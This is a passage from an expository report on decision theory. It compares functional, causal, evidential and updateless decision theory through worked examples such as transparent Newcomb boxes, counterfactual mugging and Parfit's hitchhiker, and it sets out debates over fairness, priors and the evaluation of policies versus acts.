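The answer depends on what V's "given π" means. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the possibilities by extending their comparison with two distant calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, whose answers agree because both compute the same function. A scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, so her note depends causally on the display. Both calculators also happen to be pink, but if the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

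Whether the weights depend on the policy depends on how V is read. On a causal reading, a policy changes the weights only through what it causes, in the way that a different display would cause the scribe to write a different note. On a logical reading, which FDT uses, the weights can also depend on the policy through a shared function. On an evidential reading, they can depend on it through anything the policy is evidence for, which could even include the colour of a calculator in Tokyo if the calculators' colours were reliably correlated.

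| | Causal | Evidential | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella and barometer | No | No | No |
| Smoking lesion, as usually described | No | Yes | No |
| Newcomb's boxes, policy adopted before the forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's boxes, policy adopted after the forecast | No | Yes | Yes |

Wherever the answer is "no", V is the same as W, so a causal theorist who starts comparing whole policies after the forecast will reach the same verdicts as she did by comparing acts. The evidential column differs slightly from EDT because V still uses the prior weights. Before comparing her options, an agent who follows EDT gives probability 1 to whatever she has observed.

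The logical and causal readings can also disagree when there is no predictor. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a man deciding whether to have children. He knows children would make his life miserable, but he would rather have a miserable life than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and, like him, followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he might well never have been born.

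Suppose never existing is worth 0, a miserable life with children 10, and a good life without children 30. Suppose also that the man's chance of existing would be 1 if FDT recommended having children and 0.2 if it didn't. On the logical reading, he should have children, because having them is worth 10 and not having them is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6. On the causal reading, his own disposition has no effect on whether he was born, so he should choose the life worth 30. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT. A defender of FDT can reply that Schwarz has counted only the people who were born, but that comparison is natural for a man who already knows he exists. The case also shows that someone can accept V for an agent's own dispositions without accepting FDT's version of it.

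### The transparent boxes again

With transparent boxes, the policy with the highest prior value was to leave the thousand when the million is there and take it when it isn't. By W, that policy and the policy of always taking both are worth

- Leave the thousand if the box is full: w(full) × $1,000,000 + w(empty) × $1,000
- Always take both: w(full) × $1,001,000 + w(empty) × $1,000

Always taking both wins by w(full) × $1,000, which is $500 if half the boxes are full and never more than $1,000. By V, always taking both loses, with $11,000 against $990,010.

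W predicts an agent's income only if her own policy would produce the weights it uses. Otherwise it measures how well she would use opportunities that she is unlikely to get. For example, if w(full) is 0.99, which is how often people who leave the thousand see a full box, W gives $991,000 for always taking both. But people who always take both would average much less against this predictor, because they see a full box only 1% of the time.

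Yudkowsky and Soares calculate V for one part of the policy at a time. Their agent sees a full box and asks what her procedure should output, while leaving open what she would do if the box were empty. If q is the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty one, leaving the thousand when the box is full is worth $990,000 + 0.01q × $1,000, and taking it is worth $10,010 + q × $990. (The paper misprints the sum for taking it.) Setting q to 1 gives the same $990,010 and $11,000 as before.

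Both sums include the possibility of an empty box, even though the agent can see that hers is full. An agent who follows FDT uses an observation to pick out which output of her procedure she is now choosing, rather than giving the observation probability 1. Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy at once, but as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

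### Two rival standards

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms. He answered the claim that FDT's followers do better by saying that "it depends on how success is measured". Anyone who sees a million in the transparent box gets more by following CDT. He grants that FDT's followers may face better problems to begin with, and that it makes sense to count this when it results from their own dispositions. An engineer who wanted to build the agent with the highest lifetime utility would count it. In this report's terms, the engineer maximises V on its causal reading.

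In a January 2019 comment, Schwarz proposed a test he thinks is more suitable for a theory of rational choice. He would give every theory the same large and varied set of problems, ignore how an agent came to face each one, and compare the results. He thinks selfish agents who follow CDT generally do better on this test than selfish agents who follow FDT, though he admits he can't prove it is the better test.

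Schwarz's test uses W, since every theory faces the same problems. With transparent boxes, the proof already guarantees that no agent can outscore one who takes the best act each time, so the test can't provide independent support for judging acts one by one. With an opaque box, the result depends on what counts as the same problem. If each agent gets an opaque box and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers end up richer. Two-boxers end up richer, by $1,000 a game, if the box's contents must also be the same for every agent. Schwarz presumably means that the contents should be the same, since he wants to ignore how a problem arose, but a one-boxer has no reason to accept that description of the problem.

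Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, defended nearly the opposite standard. He judges a theory by "expected utility with respect to the prior for the decision problem under consideration". MacAskill found it striking that the FDT paper never mentions this standard. Demski agreed that the paper should have included a simple setting in which the claim that FDT does best has an exact meaning. He described FDT as an umbrella term for several theories, and said the paper concentrated on cases where uncertainty about logic makes expected utility by the prior hard to define. He finds UDT a clearer example, and when he says it gets the most utility, he means the highest expected utility by its own prior.

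Demski thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. For the transparent boxes, the construction includes the forecast of the agent's choice. For CDT and EDT, a simple offer of either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 is the same choice an agent faces when the box is full. By Demski's standard, the offer is a very different problem, because no earlier event depended on how the agent would choose.

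His standard answers MacAskill's complaint about vagueness, at least where the prior is clear. But UDT is by definition the theory that does best by this standard, just as an agent who maximises act by act is bound to do best by Schwarz's. Demski replies that the two sides are still not equal, because an agent who follows CDT or EDT and can choose which theory to use on later problems would often choose FDT, whereas an agent who follows FDT would keep it. This shows that causal theorists care about V when they choose a theory for later problems but, like Greene's experiment, it doesn't settle what to do once the predictor has made its forecast.

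### The best plan and the best play from each point

Demski also explains his standard by comparing it with one-player games. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree in which either chance or the player moves at each branching point, and each path ends in a payoff. Points that the player can't tell apart form an information set. A strategy assigns one move to each information set, so it is what this discussion has been calling a policy.

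We can solve the tree by choosing the strategy with the highest expected payoff from the start. We can also require the strategy to make the best move at every point, considering only the rest of the tree (the subgame). Demski calls this requirement subgame-optimality. He describes UDT as choosing the best strategy from the start without this requirement, whereas CDT keeps it.

In ordinary one-player trees the requirement makes little difference. A player's early moves may affect which points she reaches later, but her move at a point doesn't affect how likely she was to reach it. If she has any chance of getting there, replacing a bad move with a better one improves the whole strategy. So the best strategy can include a bad move only at a point she has no chance of reaching. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) proves, without assuming probabilities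 or utilities, that choosing a whole plan in advance is equivalent to choosing step by step exactly when the agent's way of choosing is subtree perfect. Roughly, this means that her solution to the remaining part of a tree doesn't depend on the larger tree it belongs to.

The transparent-box problem doesn't fit an ordinary tree, because the move that fills the box would need a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 depending on what the player does afterwards. If we allow this, the best move at every point is to take both boxes, but the best strategy from the start is to leave the thousand when the million is there. This kind of conflict arises only when the chance of meeting a situation depends on what the agent would do in that situation. Saving money also affects which situations she meets, but it doesn't create the conflict.

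We can also draw the problem with ordinary chance moves by adding an earlier point, at which the predictor works out how the player would respond to a full box. If the player can't tell this point from the one where she really sees the boxes, her strategy must give the same answer at both. Leaving the thousand is again best from the start. But game theorists don't normally let a subgame begin in the middle of an information set, so no subgame now starts where she sees the real full box, and subgame-optimality isn't required there. A causal theorist will reject this drawing, since she is certain that the money in front of her is real. Game trees give "best overall" an exact meaning, but we still have to decide which tree represents the agent's problem.

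### Avocado or hummus

MacAskill objects to judging choices by the prior. Suppose he is choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he preferred avocado, but he has since tasted both and found evidence that he prefers hummus. According to MacAskill, avocado has the higher expected utility by his prior, and FDT would agree, but he should obviously choose hummus.

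Demski answers that a policy can respond to what the agent learns. Suppose the prior probability that the agent prefers avocado is 0.7, and that the preferred sandwich is worth 10 and the other one 4. For simplicity, suppose also that tasting always reveals the preference.

- Avocado whatever the tasting shows: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2
- Hummus whatever the tasting shows: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8
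- Whichever the tasting favours: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10

Judged by the prior, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich tastes better, which after this tasting means choosing hummus. Nobody makes a forecast about the sandwich, so the weights 0.7 and 0.3 are the same for every policy. By the earlier proof, judging the policy and judging the act must then give the same answer. MacAskill's objection works only against a theory that ignores evidence altogether. FDT does not ignore it, because its agent evaluates a separate output for each thing she might have observed.

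UDT requires an agent to use her evidence to find the act her policy assigns, without changing the weights by which she judges the policy. This gives the same result as ordinary updating in the sandwich case, but not with transparent boxes. The requirement is easy to misunderstand. Another commenter, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, recalled that the word "updatelessness" had suggested an agent who takes no input from her environment.

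*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* complains more broadly that critics of FDT ask what the agent should do given facts she can't know. It describes an agent who wakes in one of two identical white rooms. Omega chose the room by tossing a fair coin, and a pill has made her forget what happened just before she fell asleep. She may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average, so she should take it. The post claims that it makes no sense to ask whether she should take the box *if* the coin landed tails, because she can't know that it did.

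The question does make sense, and the answer is no, but the agent can't use that answer. More importantly, the two rooms don't separate the two levels of evaluation. The chance of tails is one half whatever she would do, and taking the box is both the best act given her evidence and the best policy. In counterfactual mugging the expected values are the same, but Omega has told the agent that the coin landed tails.

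The post argues that she still doesn't know the coin landed tails. If Omega predicts people by simulating them, the coin may have landed heads and she may be the simulation, hearing the same words. One reader asked what happens if the predictor analyses the agent's brain without running a simulation, which would give her no particular reason to think she might be simulated. Another replied that FDT doesn't require the agent to consider whether she is in a simulation. That is right, so FDT's answer can't rest on the simulation argument. If the agent really might be the simulation, and cares about what the real agent receives, then paying may already be her best act given her uncertainty, and judging policies adds nothing. If she knows that she is real and that the coin landed tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing, and it can come out best only if the total still gives weight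 to heads.

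## Which situations count and where the probabilities come from

To say that one theory does better overall than another, we need a list of the situations to count and a probability for each. The list can decide the result, because the followers of any theory will be poor in a hostile enough world. If a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else, EDT is the most profitable theory, whatever it recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent picks the act that comes first in the alphabet. Its followers do badly almost everywhere, but very well if a predictor rewards only them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can beat its rivals in every possible world.

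### Excluding rigged problems

Yudkowsky and Soares compare decision theories only on fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, however she arrives at that choice. A predictor who scanned an agent's brain and punished her for following CDT would be treating her unfairly. They draw this distinction because an agent can control what she does but may not control which decision procedure she has. They hope that one theory will match or beat all its rivals in fair problems, if someone can define fairness precisely. They report that they have not managed to construct a fair problem in which FDT loses.

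Greene uses a slightly different criterion. He counts only theory-extensional problems, whose conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses. He compares the problems he excludes to a trial of a flu treatment in which someone poisons all the patients who receive it and nobody else. The patients on the placebo would do better, but we would learn nothing about the treatment. Greene also requires the agent to have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation. Even under these conditions, he suspects that no theory does best in every remaining problem.

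The two tests disagree about Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon pays people who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair because the money depends on behaviour in a different dilemma, but it passes Greene's test. If we count it, which decision theory does best depends on how often agents meet each problem. Let r be the probability of meeting Newcomb's problem and 1 − r the probability of meeting Newcomb's Revenge, and suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time in both.

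- Would take one box in Newcomb's problem: r × $990,000 + (1 − r) × $11,000
- Would take both: r × $11,000 + (1 − r) × $991,000

The one-boxer does better overall only if r is greater than 0.5003. MacAskill's complaint that the most profitable theory depends on what the world is like therefore applies to any class of problems that includes both Newcomb's problem and the Revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude the Revenge because they think a theory's losses there hardly show how good it is for making decisions, so they don't have to estimate r. Two-boxers say much the same about their losses in Newcomb's problem.

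The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made this comparison in June 2026, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He describes a government that tortures everyone who believes FDT, and a predictor who fills a box with money for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He grants that these examples may seem unfair, but thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it also makes an agent's money depend on her judgement about a decision problem. Readers who defended FDT replied that anyone can invent a world where a given theory's followers are tortured, so such worlds are useless for comparing theories. That reply answers the example of the torturing government, which both tests exclude, but not the example of the predictor, who makes the same offer as in Newcomb's Revenge.

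Bentham's Bulldog also anticipates a narrower claim, that FDT gets the most of whatever utility comes from an agent's decision algorithm. A causal theorist can equally say that CDT gets the most of the utility that acts cause, so each theory does best by its own measure. He is less convincing when he says that followers of EDT do better in the smoking lesion problem because they smoke less and so tend to be healthier. This would be true only if following EDT were a sign of lacking the lesion. Suppose half of any population has the lesion, whichever theory its members follow. Half will then get cancer, and with the earlier payoffs a population of abstainers averages $500,000 and one of smokers $501,000.

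### What the outcome may depend on

A fair problem is defined as one whose outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, but Schwarz objects that the rival theories disagree about what depends on what. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often outperform FDT in fair problems. If it is causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect. Schwarz can vaguely see a third reading on which FDT's followers do better over the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he calls it "tailored to FDT".

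One way to answer him is to define fairness without mentioning dependence. James, who commented on Schwarz's post in October 2022, compared decision problems to the unit tests that programmers run on their software. In this comparison, a decision theory is a program that takes in a problem and returns a strategy, and a problem is a program that takes in a strategy and returns a score. The theory passes if no other strategy would have scored higher. The score depends only on the strategy, not on which theory produced it. James claimed that FDT passes every such test and that other theories don't. Schwarz answered that FDT is still only a sketch, and that someone has to decide what counts as passing. In his view, FDT fails every test in his post.

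A problem in a footnote by Yudkowsky and Soares shows that James's proposal doesn't exclude enough. Somebody makes a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. Suppose there are two buttons, with $100 for pressing the one that the copy doesn't press, and that Fiona and her copy both press the left one. A scoring program for this game contains the copy, so it returns $0 for "left" and $100 for "right". Carl, who follows CDT, can win by pressing the right button. Fiona can't, because if her procedure had told her to press the right one, it would have told the copy to do so too. FDT therefore fails a unit test that scores players only on which button they press, whatever theory they follow.

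Yudkowsky and Soares say that the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona, and that we should compare her result with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of *himself*. They admit that they have no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, and that they don't know whether a match always exists.

This difficulty matters because one of the best cases for FDT relies on the same kind of matching. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Fiona reasons that she and her twin will reach the same conclusion, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000. Carl reasons that his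 choice can't affect his twin's, so he and his twin both defect and get $1,000 each. In this comparison, each player faces a copy of themselves. If Carl had instead played against a copy of Fiona who believed she was facing her own twin, he would have got $1,001,000, which is more than Fiona got. Giving each player their own twin seems reasonable, since the problem is about meeting someone who reasons as you do, but it means deciding that the other player's theory should change along with the agent's.

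### Fathers and sons

Who wins in Procreation depends on the same decision. In Schwarz's case, a man is deciding whether to have children and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. We can extend the earlier numbers (0 for never existing, 10 for a miserable life with children, 30 for a good life without them) to fathers who followed CDT. The son's chance of existing is 1 if his father's theory recommended having children and 0.2 if it didn't. CDT recommends having none. FDT recommends having them only if the son's father also followed FDT, since otherwise the son's answer has no bearing on his father's. The table shows each kind of son's expected utility before anyone knows whether he will be born.

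| | Son follows FDT | Son follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Father followed FDT | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 × 30 = 30 |
| Father followed CDT | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |

Schwarz compares the two sons in the top row, and CDT does much better. Counting people who were never born wouldn't help FDT, because if the father followed FDT, his son is certain to exist whichever theory the son follows.

Heighn, who defends FDT, objects that the case treats the theories unequally. According to omnizoid (the name Bentham's Bulldog uses on the discussion site LessWrong), in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn's complaint is that the story punishes people for following FDT rather than for what they decide, because a son with such a father can't do better than have children. Omnizoid replied that the son could do better by following CDT. Heighn answered that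 following CDT wasn't one of the son's options, since the question was whether to have children.

On Heighn's view, an equal comparison would give every son a father who followed the son's own theory. FDT wins that comparison, between the top left and bottom right of the table, by 10 to 6. Someone who accepts the usual comparison in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where each player's twin follows the same theory as the player, has some reason to accept this one too. But Heighn's claim that the son can't do better than have children relies on FDT's account of what he can do. A causal theorist will say that the son already exists, that he can remain childless, and that doing so would give him the life worth 30.

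James raised a different objection, that the case is impossible. The son has children because his own existence depended on his father's doing the same, but the story gives the father no such reason. Father and son must therefore have faced different choices, so the son's decision isn't tied to his father's. Schwarz replied that he had claimed only that the son has reason to *believe* his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can both handle such a belief without paradox. This reply is a good answer to the charge of impossibility but a weaker defense of the claim about fair problems, because fairness requires accurate beliefs.

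A case that Schwarz worked out with another commenter in 2020 avoids the problem about ancestors. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday she asks him to give $9 back, though she can do nothing to him if he refuses. She convinces him of the following story. Before paying him, she worked out whether FDT would recommend returning the money to someone in his current position. It would, and this amused her so much that she paid him $20. Otherwise she would have paid him only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he compares $20 − $9 = $11 with $10, returns the $9 and ends up with $11. If he follows CDT, he keeps the full $20.

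Alice treats both Freds alike and doesn't try to find out which theory Fred follows, so it is hard to accuse her of punishing anyone for following a particular theory. A scoring program for this problem would assign $20 to keeping the money and $11 to returning it. Heighn can still reply that if Alice had worked out what Fred's *own* theory recommends, a Fred who followed CDT would have received $10 and kept it, and a Fred who followed FDT would have ended up with a dollar more.

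These cases show that FDT is not always the best theory for an agent who wants her own way of choosing to have the best effects. She would do better with a theory that took account of predictions about her but ignored what FDT had led other people to do. Heighn has shown that FDT can do better when the theory changes for everyone in the story who follows or consults it. Greene's experiment, which favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, counts against FDT here, because giving Fred a different theory on Monday morning would not change what Alice found when she studied FDT. A defender of FDT can still exclude all such cases as unfair, but then, as Schwarz said, she would be using FDT's notion of dependence to choose the problems on which to test FDT.

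### Paying after the coin has landed

Demski proposed taking one problem at a time and judging policies by the prior for that problem. This avoids the question of how common each problem is, but an agent's probabilities also change during a single problem. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent it landed tails, and asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she was someone who would pay on tails. Nesov stipulates that her choice affects nothing else, so she can't hope to be repaid later. CDT and EDT both refuse, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, and UDT pays.

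Let p be the probability of heads at the point when we assess her policy. A policy of paying is then worth p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100, and a policy of refusing is worth $0.

| Point of assessment | Probability of heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| After a witness who is right 99% of the time reports tails | 0.01 | $1 |
| After a witness who is right 99.9% of the time reports tails | 0.001 | −$89.90 |
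| After seeing the coin herself | 0 | −$100 |

Paying is the better policy as long as p is above 1/101, or about 0.0099. Every row compares the same two policies, so it isn't enough to evaluate policies instead of acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which uses diagrams that show an agent's decision rule separately from her decision, makes this point more generally. To act as she would ideally have committed herself to act, an agent has to choose a decision rule and also stop conditioning on what she has observed. The paper adds that it is somewhat hard to think of a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule makes any difference unless she also stops conditioning. The verdict then depends on which observations she sets aside.

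In some problems, it seems obvious which situations count and how likely each one is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, although nobody in it announces a prediction. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who understands how she reasons, then states a probability x that the card is high, and Alice loses x² dollars. If she shows her low cards, she loses nothing when she has one. But Bob will then take a hidden card to be high, so she loses $1 whenever she has a high card, and her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents each time. Showing a low card would save her 25 cents once she has drawn it, but players who do this lose twice as much on average. The game begins before the deal, so we assess her policy from that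 point, when high and low cards are equally likely.

The post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where the 0.5 in the usual calculation for counterfactual mugging comes from. Someone who hears about the problem in advance can use 0.5 because, for her, the coin could still land either way. Nesov's agent learns about the offer and the result in the same speech. She never knew the rules while thinking heads had an even chance, so the $4,950 is what paying would be worth to a person she might have been but never was.

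We might instead go back to a time before she had heard of Omega, but then we have to count other possibilities. A comment on *counterfactual mugging* introduces a rival being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. The agent has a box from which either No-mega or Omega will emerge. Suppose the two are equally likely. If Omega emerges, it tosses its coin and proceeds as before.

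| Point of assessment | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the box opens | 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 | 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $5,000 |
| After Omega emerges, before the toss | $4,950 | $0 |
| After the coin lands tails | −$100 | $0 |

The best policy is to refuse when judged from the first point, to pay from the second, and to refuse again from the third. From the first point, refusing is better if No-mega is even half as likely as Omega. No-mega is unfair by the standard of Yudkowsky and Soares, since it rewards people for what they would do in someone else's game. That is a reason to leave it out of a contest between theories, but not a reason for the agent to think it less likely. If she chooses her policy by her prior, she has to include every being she thinks she might have met. Under UDT, she should pay only if her prior favours beings like Omega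 strongly enough over beings like No-mega, and most people have no evidence about either.

An agent who always uses her latest probabilities can also end up with less money, as a symmetric version of the mugging shows. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. Someone who pays on both results always ends up with $9,900, and someone who refuses on both always ends up with nothing, so we can compare them without knowing the probability of heads. But an agent who takes the result as settled sees that paying costs her $100 and has no effect on whether she gets the $10,000. She refuses, and since she would have refused on the other result for the same reason, she gets nothing.

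### How far back to go

If the latest point is too late and there is no natural beginning, we could instead use the beliefs the agent actually had at some earlier time. But people start out with many false beliefs. A woman might have grown up certain that spirits reward anyone who refuses to give money to strangers. Judged by what she believed at six, her best policy is to refuse Omega. What she has learned since could help her work out which situation she is in, but it couldn't change the weight she gave to the spirits at six.

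Another candidate is Meacham's proposal to use the credences an agent would have before she had any evidence. Such credences contain no childhood errors, but it is hard to say what they are. Greene objected that, on a causal reading, the choice between one box and two depends on how probable it is that the prediction still lies ahead, and an agent without evidence has no idea what the date is. Suppose we spread her credence evenly over an 80-year life, about 29,200 days. With a nearly perfect predictor and the usual payoffs, she should take one box only if that probability is above 0.001, which means the prediction must come after her first month of life. If the transparent box held $100,000, the threshold would rise to 0.1, and the prediction would have to come after she turns eight. Neither date has anything to do with how much richer one-boxers are. FDT avoids this difficulty because its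 agent doesn't ask whether the prediction has already happened, though she still needs a probability for No-mega.

She might have to set aside mathematical knowledge as well as evidence about the world. Omega could replace the coin with a question about some distant digit of pi, and ask for $100 if the digit is odd. A person who hasn't calculated the digit may think odd and even equally likely. But ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so if the digit is odd, any prior that follows the theory is already certain of it. A policy of paying is then worth −$100 from any such prior, however early. Paying can be the best policy only when judged from a point before she knows certain facts of arithmetic. It is hard to say how much arithmetic she should set aside, or why she should set aside this digit but not how to calculate $4,950.

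Demski's own answer is that whoever states a decision problem should also state how agents come to be in it, which fixes the prior. This works well for problems on paper. The card game begins before the deal under its rules, and anyone who retells counterfactual mugging could stipulate that it begins before the toss. But when something surprising has just happened to an agent, nobody has stated the problem for her, and several descriptions of how she got there may fit everything she knows.

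Defenders of policy-level evaluation could point out that every theory of expected utility relies on a prior, and that there is no agreed way to choose one. The choice usually matters less as evidence comes in. Two people who start with different views about a coin's bias, for example, will come to agree if they watch enough tosses. The same is true of agents who follow UDT as long as their policies don't affect which situations they meet, because they then act as they would if they had updated. But in Newcomb-style problems, two UDT agents can see the same evidence, agree about which situation they are in, and still disagree about whether to pay Omega, because one gave more weight to No-mega at the start. More evidence won't resolve the disagreement if they already took it into account when they chose their policies.

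It is also unclear whether an agent could have had the required prior. *Embedded Agency* calls UDT an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but says that it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An ideal Bayesian prior meets this condition because it contains all the possibilities, but a person who hasn't heard of Omega has no probability for such a being and no policy for dealing with it. Once she hears of it, she has to work out what probability she should have given it, and by then she already knows that the coin landed tails and that paying will cost her $100.

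## Whether the best policy makes its acts rational

Even if everyone agreed on the prior and on which situations count, and so on which policy has the highest expected utility, an agent already in one of those situations could still ask why she should follow that policy now. Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates this question. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a woman is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a ride to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the hitchhiker, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. She can promise to pay and mean it, or promise and then keep her money.

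- Promise and pay: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
- Promise and don't pay: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Paying is the better policy by $979,010. But once the hitchhiker is safely in the city, paying costs her $1,000 and brings her nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, while FDT recommends paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent-box problem with a ride in place of the million. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these people are reacting to how the stories are told, since death in the desert is vivid and cheating someone who saved your life seems wrong.

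### The inference from policy to act

The argument for paying goes as follows.

1. The policy with the highest expected utility includes paying the driver on arrival.
2. The correct decision theory is the one that yields the best policy.
3. An act is rational if and only if the correct decision theory prescribes it.
4. So an act is rational if and only if the best policy prescribes it, and the hitchhiker should pay.

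A causal theorist accepts step 1. She agrees with the sums, and in the desert she would gladly sign something that forced her to pay. Her objection to the rest depends on what "correct" means. If the correct theory is the one it is most useful for an agent to have, step 2 is close to a definition, but step 3 needs an argument that whatever a useful theory prescribes is rational. If the correct theory is the one that is right about which acts are rational, step 3 is trivial, but step 2 needs an argument that the most useful theory to have is also the true one. The argument seems to need no further premise only if "correct" changes its meaning between the two steps.

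### A man who makes himself irrational

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) attacked the principle that if it is rational for someone to cause himself to have a motive, and irrational for him to cause himself to lose it, then it can't be irrational for him to act on that motive.

In Parfit's counterexample, a robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. Unless the robber gets the gold within five minutes, he will start shooting the man's children one by one. Handing it over is dangerous because the robber might kill the whole family to stop them identifying his car. Refusing is also dangerous because he might kill one child to show that he is serious. The man remembers reading Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* and swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says that he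 loves his children and so would like the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Neither threats nor torture can now make him open the safe, so the robber may as well leave.

It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to reverse its effects while the robber is in the house. But the man's behaviour under the drug is still irrational, so the principle is false. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

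Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having. He answered that the mad behaviour was useful because it convinced the robber. Parfit (2001) therefore changed the story in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so he needs no further convincing. The man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that even these acts are rational.

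This is a good objection to judging acts by the dispositions that produce them, but a defender of policy-level evaluation can accept it. A policy assigns an act to each situation separately. Ignoring the robber and sparing the manuscripts is a better policy than ignoring him and burning them, even if the drug leaves the man unable to carry it out. So the best policy does not include burning the manuscripts, but it does include paying the driver, because the driver is trying to predict that payment.

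Another of Parfit's cases is harder to avoid. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see how the other is disposed to act. One has a bomb and hopes to enslave his neighbour by regularly threatening to set it off. The neighbour protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would not lead to slavery. Refusing would kill them both, but the neighbour's policy of ignoring threats requires it. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse. Parfit thinks it would be irrational, even if the disposition had saved the neighbour's life in the past.

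### What a theory evaluates

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses distinctions from moral philosophy to explain how the inference goes wrong. Moral philosophers evaluate characters, motives and sets of rules as well as acts. An evaluation is direct if it depends on the thing's own consequences, and indirect if it depends on how the thing relates to something else. The philosopher Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism, for example, evaluates sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set. On this view, a right act need not have the best consequences of the acts available.

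| Theory | What it evaluates directly | What makes an act right or rational |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Acts | It produces the most wellbeing |
| Rule consequentialism | Sets of rules | The best rules allow it |
| CDT | Acts | Its effects have the highest expected utility |
| Policy-level evaluation | Policies | The best policy assigns it to the situation |

MacAskill also separates a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, an act utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may do more good by being kind to her friends and almost never lying than by calculating. Someone could even meet the utilitarian criterion in every choice without having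 heard of utilitarianism.

He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly looking for the best decision procedure, because they usually ask which theory would bring an agent the most utility over her life. They judge an act indirectly, by whether it conforms to that procedure. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts directly, so he finds it odd to compare them with FDT as rivals. He adds that none of the three would be the best procedure for a human being, because no brain could do the calculations at every moment. He is glad that he relies on rough heuristics instead.

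Demski answers the point about heuristics by arguing that we can evaluate the output of an agent's algorithm for one input, rather than a lifelong procedure. This makes the point weaker than it looks, because whether a person could run FDT all day doesn't affect which output would be best when the hitchhiker reaches the city.

### Approving of the disposition but not the act

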